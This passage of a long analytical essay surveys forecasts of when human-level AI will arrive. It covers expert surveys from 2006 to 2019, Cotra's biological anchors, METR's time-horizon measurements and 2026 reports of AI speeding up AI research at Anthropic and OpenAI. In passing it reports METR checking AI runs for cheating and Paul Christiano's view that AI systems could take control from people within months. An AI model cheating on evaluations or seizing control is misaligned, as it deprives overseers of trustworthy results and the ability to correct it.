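| Three AI conferences, 2018 | 164 (40%) | AI does 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Ford's interviewees, 2018 | 18 of 23 | human-level AI | 2093 |
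| Machine learning authors, 2019 | 524 (20%) | machines do over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |

### Polls at conferences

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, to mark 50 years since the workshop that launched the field. McCarthy, Minsky, Kurzweil, Brooks and Horvitz spoke. The organisers had the audience answer multiple-choice questions on wireless voting devices. They never published the answers, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 23 said within 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years and 50 said never.

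No later survey found so many sceptics, and the wording is probably part of the reason. "Every other aspect" could include emotion and consciousness, which a machine may not need to do a job. Votes on another question that day support this reading. Only 15 of 110 people thought that nobody would ever understand the brain's organisation well enough to simulate human thought. Nearly half, 51, thought it would take 50 years at most, but five years later Allen and Greaves based their case for a long wait on the slowness of brain science.

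Conferences on general intelligence attracted more optimistic people. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire, which was not anonymous, to 21 people at a conference on AGI. The group gave a machine a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. They thus expected matching a nine-year-old to take more than half the time needed to reach the Nobel level, much as Good had supposed in 1962. Two years later Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at the Winter Intelligence conference, many of whom had also attended the 2009 meeting. Their median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

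Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample for their own 2012–13 survey, so they approached four groups. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among people from two AGI conferences, 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the most-cited AI authors. These dates are fairly close, even though the groups disagreed about how HLMI might be achieved. In the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation might contribute a good deal, while none of the most-cited authors did. The respondents therefore probably did not work out their dates from a plan for building HLMI.

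About 30 respondents ticked a box for the view that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, yet only two said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%, so the others must have skipped the question about dates or contradicted themselves. In a comment reproduced in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent pointed out that the definition's target of "most professions" is easier to meet if "scientist" counts as one profession than if nuclear fission researchers and every other speciality count separately. On a generous count, this respondent thought, machines might have reached the target already.

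### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Bostrom cited the 2012–13 results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen had founded, thought the surveys gave a misleading picture of expert opinion and arranged one of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent it in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. It contained a single question, on when "we will achieve Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense of the word. Eighty fellows replied:

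| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| in the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| in the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| in more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| never | 20 | 25% |

Superintelligence is a much harder target than human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom had asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and their median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years and a 75% chance within 30. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2035 could therefore easily have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence.

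None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, a period that ended in March 2026, counting from the survey, or on 20 September 2026, counting from Etzioni's article on it. No machine had met the definition by then, so all of them were right. This was an easy test, though, because a fellow who saw a 30% chance within ten years would also have chosen a later answer.

Etzioni used the results to argue in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried about the danger. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked the fellows about danger. Etzioni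 had called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that those who chose that answer saw no threat. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The two sides disagreed little about dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put even odds of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so Dafoe and Russell would have expected a majority to answer "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, reported that a more detailed comparison by the pair had found the two sets of results similar. Bostrom himself had written that the surveys' medians put too little probability on late arrival.

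Dafoe and Russell also warned against being confident that a technology will never arrive. Their example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because they chose it for its outcome. In a November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his view that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data.

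His data can't show whether the fellows expected a wait of decades or centuries, because two-thirds of them chose "more than 25 years", which covers both 26 years and 500. The AI@50 vote has the same weakness, since its last answer before "never" was "more than 50 years".

### Every task in 45 years, every job in 122

Grace and colleagues' survey from May and June 2016 avoids this problem because respondents gave their own numbers. The team wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine.

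A random subset instead estimated the chance of full automation of labour, putting it at 50% within 122 years and 10% within 20.

The two groups came from the same population and were assigned their question at random, so the 77-year difference is unlikely to reflect a difference between the people. It is also in the wrong direction, because full automation should come no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The condition in the occupations question is, if anything, slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that somebody *could* build the machines. The researchers had meant the questions as two ways of asking about the same event. In the questionnaire for the 2022 round, AI Impacts (2022) still listed the occupations version under the heading "HLMI via jobs".

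The 45-year and 122-year estimates are inconsistent with each other, so they can't both be right, although no respondent contradicted themselves by giving one of them.

The team also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, including the respondents' own. The answers may help explain the gap. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until a 50% chance that machines could take over each job, grouped by where respondents took their first degree.

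| Event | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task | 30 | 74 |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 109 | 124 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 104 | 169 |

A machine that outperforms people at every task must also outperform them at AI research, yet both groups expected the automation of AI research to come at least 50 years after the automation of every task. The researchers later suggested that the word "occupations" made respondents think of physical work, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AI research involves hardly any. Respondents who had studied in Asia even expected machines to do every occupation five years before they could do AI research, which is impossible, though a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

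Perhaps "task" made respondents think of the short, well-defined problems on which they test their programs, while "job" made them think of choosing what to work on, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for the result. Respondents also knew AI research well, and people who know a job well can think of many parts of it that would be hard for a machine. Both explanations are guesses. If either is right, the later date may be the more considered one, because it accounts for more of the work. But if respondents were thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, as the researchers also suggested, the later date is too late as an estimate of when machines could do the work.

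One survey of one population in one summer produced both the 45-year figure, which supports "decades", and the 122-year figure, which supports "centuries". A reader who sees only one of them should treat it as uncertain by at least the 77 years between them. That gap is larger than any difference the team found between types of respondent.

Forecasts also depended, though less, on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats because nobody knew which was more accurate. Judging by their regression, people who named the year for a given probability gave waits about 29% shorter than people who named the probability for a given year. Zhang and colleagues found a bigger effect in 2019. They describe it as 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the waits were about 43% shorter.

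### How many answers become one date

Grace and colleagues calculated a single date for 352 people by fitting a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. Two numbers define each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time.

The averaged forecast differs from that of a typical respondent. For full automation of labour, the median individual answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years, because a minority expected rapid progress. It reached 50% after 122 years, later than the median answer, because some people gave very distant dates. Averaging turns disagreement between people into extra uncertainty in the group's forecast, which is reasonable if we don't know whom to believe.

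A small example shows how much the results depend on the method. Suppose three forecasters each think that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. They give it a 50% chance of arriving within 20, 40 and 400 years, respectively. Now suppose the third forecaster answers "never" instead, and the researchers either count that answer as a probability of zero or leave it out.

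| Method | 20, 40 and 400 years | 20, 40 and "never" | "Never" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 50% points | 153 years | no answer | 30 years |
| Median of the 50% points | 40 years | 40 years | 30 years |
| Year when the averaged curve reaches 50% | 51 years | 58 years | 28 years |

A mean cannot include an answer of "never", so that answer has to be dropped. When this group's most sceptical member changes their answer from 400 years to "never", the group's mean estimate becomes more optimistic.

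Real answers from the 2018 conference survey show the same divergence. For a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the median forecast was 50 years away and the mean was 106. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded it from these figures. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer for at least one target.

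When many people answer "never", an averaged probability curve may barely reach 50%. At AI@50, 41% of voters chose "never". If each of them meant a probability of zero, the group's average could not rise above 59%, and it would reach 50% only once the other voters were, on average, about 85% sure that human-level AI had arrived.

A respondent who answered "never" could still think that machines might become impressive. Mark Bishop, who gave that answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey, allowed that machines might match people in several separate professions. He commented that he had to answer "never" because he read HLMI as one system that could do most professions at once, and he couldn't see how a program would combine them.

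Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everybody's shape numbers and the median of everybody's stretch numbers, and drew one curve from the two. In the example above, this gives the middle forecaster's 40 years. They preferred this method because extreme answers affect it less and because there is evidence that it leads to more accurate forecasts. It made little difference to the HLMI date, which came out as 2058 from the 2016 answers. It made more difference to other forecasts from those answers, such as the date for even odds of an AI-written bestseller, which was 2049 with the averaged curve and 2059 with the new method.

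Neither method can represent the view that human-level AI will never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues warned readers to keep this in mind when interpreting the distant part of the curve. The date by which researchers supposedly gave human-level AI a 90% chance therefore deserves less trust than the 50% date.

### Ford's interviewees and the survey of 2019

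Between February and August 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom and Etzioni. He asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five refused to guess, and most of the others wished to remain anonymous. The 18 guesses in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) ranged from 2029 (Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks). The mean, 2099, was close to the median, 2093, because no guess was later than 2200. Four people expected to wait less than 50 years, and seven expected to wait a century or more.

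Ford noted that this was much later than the dates from most other surveys, which had clustered between 2040 and 2050, and he suggested that some of those surveys had included people from outside AI research. That can't explain the difference from the 2016 survey, in which every respondent had published on machine learning. We also can't safely conclude that the field's leaders are more cautious than its ordinary members. In 2016, how often a researcher had been cited did not predict their date, and the most-cited authors in the 2012–13 survey had a median of 2050. Almost all the interviews lasted at least an hour, and talking about the obstacles may make people more careful than filling in a 12-minute form does. The dates were still guesses, and 13 of the 18 were a multiple of ten years from 2018.

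Zhang and colleagues ran the largest survey of the period in the autumn of 2019. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the two conferences Grace's team had used, and 524 replied. As a group, the 289 who gave a usable forecast put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence arriving by 2060. The same method gives 2058 for the 2016 answers.

Zhang and colleagues saw this as a sign that opinion was stable, but they had changed the definition. They asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In 2016 the target had been every task, done both better and more cheaply. The easier target should have had an earlier date, so either researchers had become less optimistic in three years or they paid little attention to the definition.

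The team could partly check this, because it had also sent the question in its original wording to all 352 respondents from 2016. It could match 49 people's answers from both years, and this group's 50% date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. With 49 people, a change of that size could be chance, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant.

Forecasts of narrower achievements moved the other way, with the 2019 respondents giving earlier dates than those of 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, about 25 years sooner than before, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, about 29 years sooner. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey set a stricter condition, that somebody had reached the milestone and made the result public. The 2016 survey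 required only that a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. Respondents who expected the milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect human-level AI early, so they don't seem to have based their long-range forecasts on their short-range ones.

The milestones also allow a first check of the forecasts' accuracy. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about four of them by the start of 2022, though anything from one to seven would have been consistent with the forecasts. AI reached two, both sooner than expected. In 2020, a program from DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis led, beat a human benchmark on a set of Atari video games, which the 2016 respondents had given even odds of happening by 2033. A poker program beat top professionals in July 2019, two years before the forecast date. As a group, the respondents were not obviously too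 hopeful or too cautious about the next five years, but this is only slight evidence about how well they could judge the next 45.

### Who answered, and where they came from

People who think human-level AI is impossible or incoherent have little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom invited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised the field since 1965, but he refused, writing that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." Tom Ziemke took part but complained that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. Bishop suspected that the choice of groups had made the results too optimistic.

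To test whether sceptics had been less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email to do so. Three did. The two from the most-cited list gave dates earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. The results don't support the idea that sceptics had stayed away, but three people are too few to rule it out, especially as the other 25 still did not reply.

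Grace and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by not mentioning the survey's topic in the invitation. They also compared 406 people who had responded with 399 who had not. The two groups were similar in most ways, although the nonrespondents had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's date for HLMI, so this imbalance probably didn't affect the result much. The comparison would not have detected a difference in opinion unrelated to the characteristics it covered.

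At the 2018 conferences, enthusiasts for human-level AI gave earlier dates, but they don't seem to have been keener to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached 120 people at the human-level AI conference, and 45 (37.5%) finished the survey. At the two broader conferences, 119 of 286 did (about 42%). The researchers report completion rates of 50.6% for the enthusiasts and 37.5% for the others, but their own counts don't support those figures. The enthusiasts' effect on the overall result therefore came from the decision to include their conference.

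Differences between fields were small, as in Walsh's comparison of AI researchers with roboticists. The 548 members of the public who answered his survey had a median of 2039 for HLMI, against 2061 for the AI researchers. They had found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten professional poker players, so they were not a representative sample, and reading about an AI success may have influenced their answers.

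The 2016 survey found a large difference by region. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents. The two regional groups agreed about the near future, and both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in just over ten years. Their forecasts were about ten years apart for surgeons and 64 years apart for full automation of labour. These researchers read the same papers and went to the same conferences, and they seem to have judged existing technology similarly but differed in how far they were willing to extrapolate its progress.

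In 2019 Zhang and colleagues again found shorter timelines among people who had studied in Asia than among those who had studied in North America, but they cautioned that the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they had made. The pattern also disappears when researchers are grouped by where they live. In the 2018 conference survey, residents of Asia gave, if anything, later dates than residents of North America, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test that difference directly. Many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by 2016, so the explanation may be their education, their culture, or which researchers go abroad to work.

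In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four questions about near-term events, such as progress in self-driving cars and an upcoming contest between an AI system and professional video-game players. Of 157 experts, 41 expressed complete certainty on at least one of these questions by answering 0% or 100%.

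## Trend extrapolations that put human-level AI years away, 2020 to 2026

Most people who answered these surveys named a date without showing how they got it. Forecasters who expect human-level AI within years are more likely to publish a calculation. They choose something they can measure, such as the computation used to train an AI system, estimate how fast it is growing, and calculate when it will reach a level they equate with human ability. Moravec did this with the price of computing. His successors have better data, but they still have to decide what level counts as human, and much of the disagreement is about that choice.

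### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she meant software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She defined it by its economic effect rather than its abilities, but readers have usually treated her date as one for human-level AI.

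Cotra estimated how much computation it takes to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated how much it takes to run one. She put the brain's computation at about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. She thought a neural network as capable as a brain would need about 10^16, because it would probably be less efficient. She then used six comparisons, which she called anchors, to estimate the total computation needed for training. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low.

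| Anchor | What training takes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a brain does in about 32 years, 10^24 operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
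| Genome | a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | the computation of every nervous system in our evolutionary past, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
| None of these | far more than the anchors imply | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors differ in how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, so each example takes little computation. One that learns to run a business might have to act for months before anyone could judge the result, so each example would take months of computation.

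To convert computation requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's output. At these rates, the ratio of affordable to required computation doubles about 1.3 times a year. A thousandfold shortfall would disappear in just under eight years, or in about twelve and a half if spending were no longer rising.

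At these rates, the date is far less uncertain than the anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, but the dates they imply are only 43 to 71 years apart. Winfield's estimate of the resources evolution used looked like a barrier because it left out such trends.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's review *Biological Anchors*. The forecast therefore put transformative AI most likely decades away, with about a one in five chance that it would not arrive by 2100.

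Two years later, Cotra shortened her median timeline from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had improved faster than she expected, and she had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough to produce transformative AI. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the change doesn't reflect faster progress.

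Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up better than her critics', including her view that more computation would keep producing more capable systems. It also concluded that her date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. These conclusions can both be true, because if all three trends run twice as fast as she assumed, the predicted wait halves whichever anchor is right. But 2052 is still a long way off, so the post compared her date with other people's newer forecasts, not with an outcome.

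### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra had to guess how training computation relates to ability, whereas METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and for some tasks it relies on experts' estimates. The AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

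*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1. It succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended. Systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task.

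The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Forecasters citing METR can therefore use doubling times from about three to seven months.

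The measurements are also rough. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complained that readers overstate its precision. METR had estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The correction that METR (2026) described in March was minor by comparison, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

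A more basic worry is that doublings may not all be equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. He found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Systems would therefore have seemed to improve unusually fast while their horizons were in that range. This can't explain the more recent pace, though, because that growth was all above 30 minutes. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 within nine months, which is a doubling about every four months even after the 20% correction.

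In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. It no longer had enough long tasks, and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

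### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the best systems had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, and the goal is a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to become 125 times as long, which takes just under seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
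| 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 8 or 32 hours rather than 16, the projected date moves by one doubling time. METR's first paper extended the slower trend, in which horizons double every seven months, and projected that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 hours) in 2030. The same pace starting from 16 hours in May 2026 gives 2028, because horizons have grown faster than that trend since the paper came out.

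But a system with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail half of its year-long tasks. On the example curve above, reaching 80% success takes two more doublings, or another 8 to 14 months. Some work isn't worth automating below 98% success, which takes between five and six doublings from the 50% level, or roughly two to three years. METR has too few tasks to check whether the curve holds that far out.

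The tasks are also mostly from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other fields were growing exponentially too, but from very different levels. Horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both horizons double at the same pace, screen work reaches any given horizon about two to four years after software. The January essay put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

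METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A two-hour task is one that a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Most month-long or year-long work involves other people, but none of METR's earlier tasks involved interaction with a human. The January essay concludes that the tests can't settle whether a system with a three-year horizon could take over a three-year project with no supervision, or only with as much feedback as an employee gets from a manager.

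Forecasts of AI's time horizon depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon on the same tasks is only hours or days. If this is right, AI has already passed the 2,000-hour mark on one kind of work, but hardly anybody would call the result human-level.

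The calculation gives a date for human-level AI only if AI systems become much more reliable, the trend extends to work that is vague, collaborative or hard to check, and AI catches up in the fields where it is weaker. The surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also requires AI to do physical work and cost less than people, and the time horizon measures neither. The calculation is good evidence that AI will soon do very long software tasks. For AGI defined as AI that can do most non-physical work, it gives a date closer to the earliest plausible one than to a median.

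### When the doublings get faster

The table uses a constant doubling time. There is a good argument that the doubling time would have to shorten at some point, because an AI system that could do anything a person can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time would never reach.

Small changes in this assumption have large effects. If every doubling takes four months, seven doublings take 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven take 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each later one takes 10% longer, seven take 38 months, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

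The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts on METR's horizons. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In a later update, the group said that improvements to its model had shortened its timelines only slightly.

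An automated coder is a narrower target than human-level AI. Its predicted date also depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and forecasters have little data on that. According to METR's January essay, changing that one number in the project's model can move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The forecasters have to choose the number by judgement, so their median reflects opinion as much as measurement.

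### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1959, Good wrote that an intelligent machine would design a better one and set off an explosion of progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the modern version, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

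Whether AI can keep accelerating its own development depends on how much each generation speeds up research and how much more research the next one requires. Suppose each new generation lets researchers work 40% faster. If the next generation takes 30% more research than the last, it arrives in 93% of the time (1.3 ÷ 1.4), and progress keeps speeding up. If it takes 50% more, it arrives in 107% of the time, and progress slows even with AI's substantial help. The second case is Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, with machines added to the workforce. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

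The best evidence of a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training computation had not caused this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

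Cotra, who now works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, used it to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in steps:

- The growth of training computation hadn't sped up, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. For example, if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, their half must triple for the total to double. Cotra allowed for a two- to threefold increase.
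- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Producing two to three times as much with the same computers then takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. She guessed that the figure was now about ten.

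Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra noted how well this matched her own figure. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and her figure could easily have come out at four or twenty, so the match is weaker than it looks. If AI's help does keep compounding, her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her model had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

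The evidence for compounding is still weak. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as following a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A self-sustaining loop should keep making the line steeper, and a year is a short time in which to distinguish that from a single change of speed. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over the year, but Cotra's third step implies that a growing contribution may be needed just to keep progress at its new, constant pace.

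METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could make its estimate too low. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

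Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The speed-up is also clearest in three models the company hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

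OpenAI's figures give a more detailed picture of what AI can do without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, but these agents still failed on most tasks of a few hours when the benchmark horizon had passed 16 hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concluded that humans remain central to its research. The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that performance on real work falls further behind the benchmark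 projections every month.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train systems on huge numbers of attempts.

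A self-sustaining loop would need AI to do the parts of research that can't be graded automatically, such as deciding what to study next. METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations for its staff, who judged none of them useful. In another test, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover only two kinds of judgement, but unless AI had a good deal of judgement, people would still have to steer the research, and their speed would limit how fast the loop could run.

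### Changed minds and company targets

The report on Anthropic led several forecasters to revise their dates again, as Mowshowitz described in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts. Mowshowitz thought there was a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He complained that people were treating as news what the companies had been saying for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

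Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do. In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer. That month he put the wait at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He was struck by how much knowledge a language model holds with far fewer connections than a human brain, and thought its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a model can also pool what each learns, which people can't do.

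| Forecaster | Event | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
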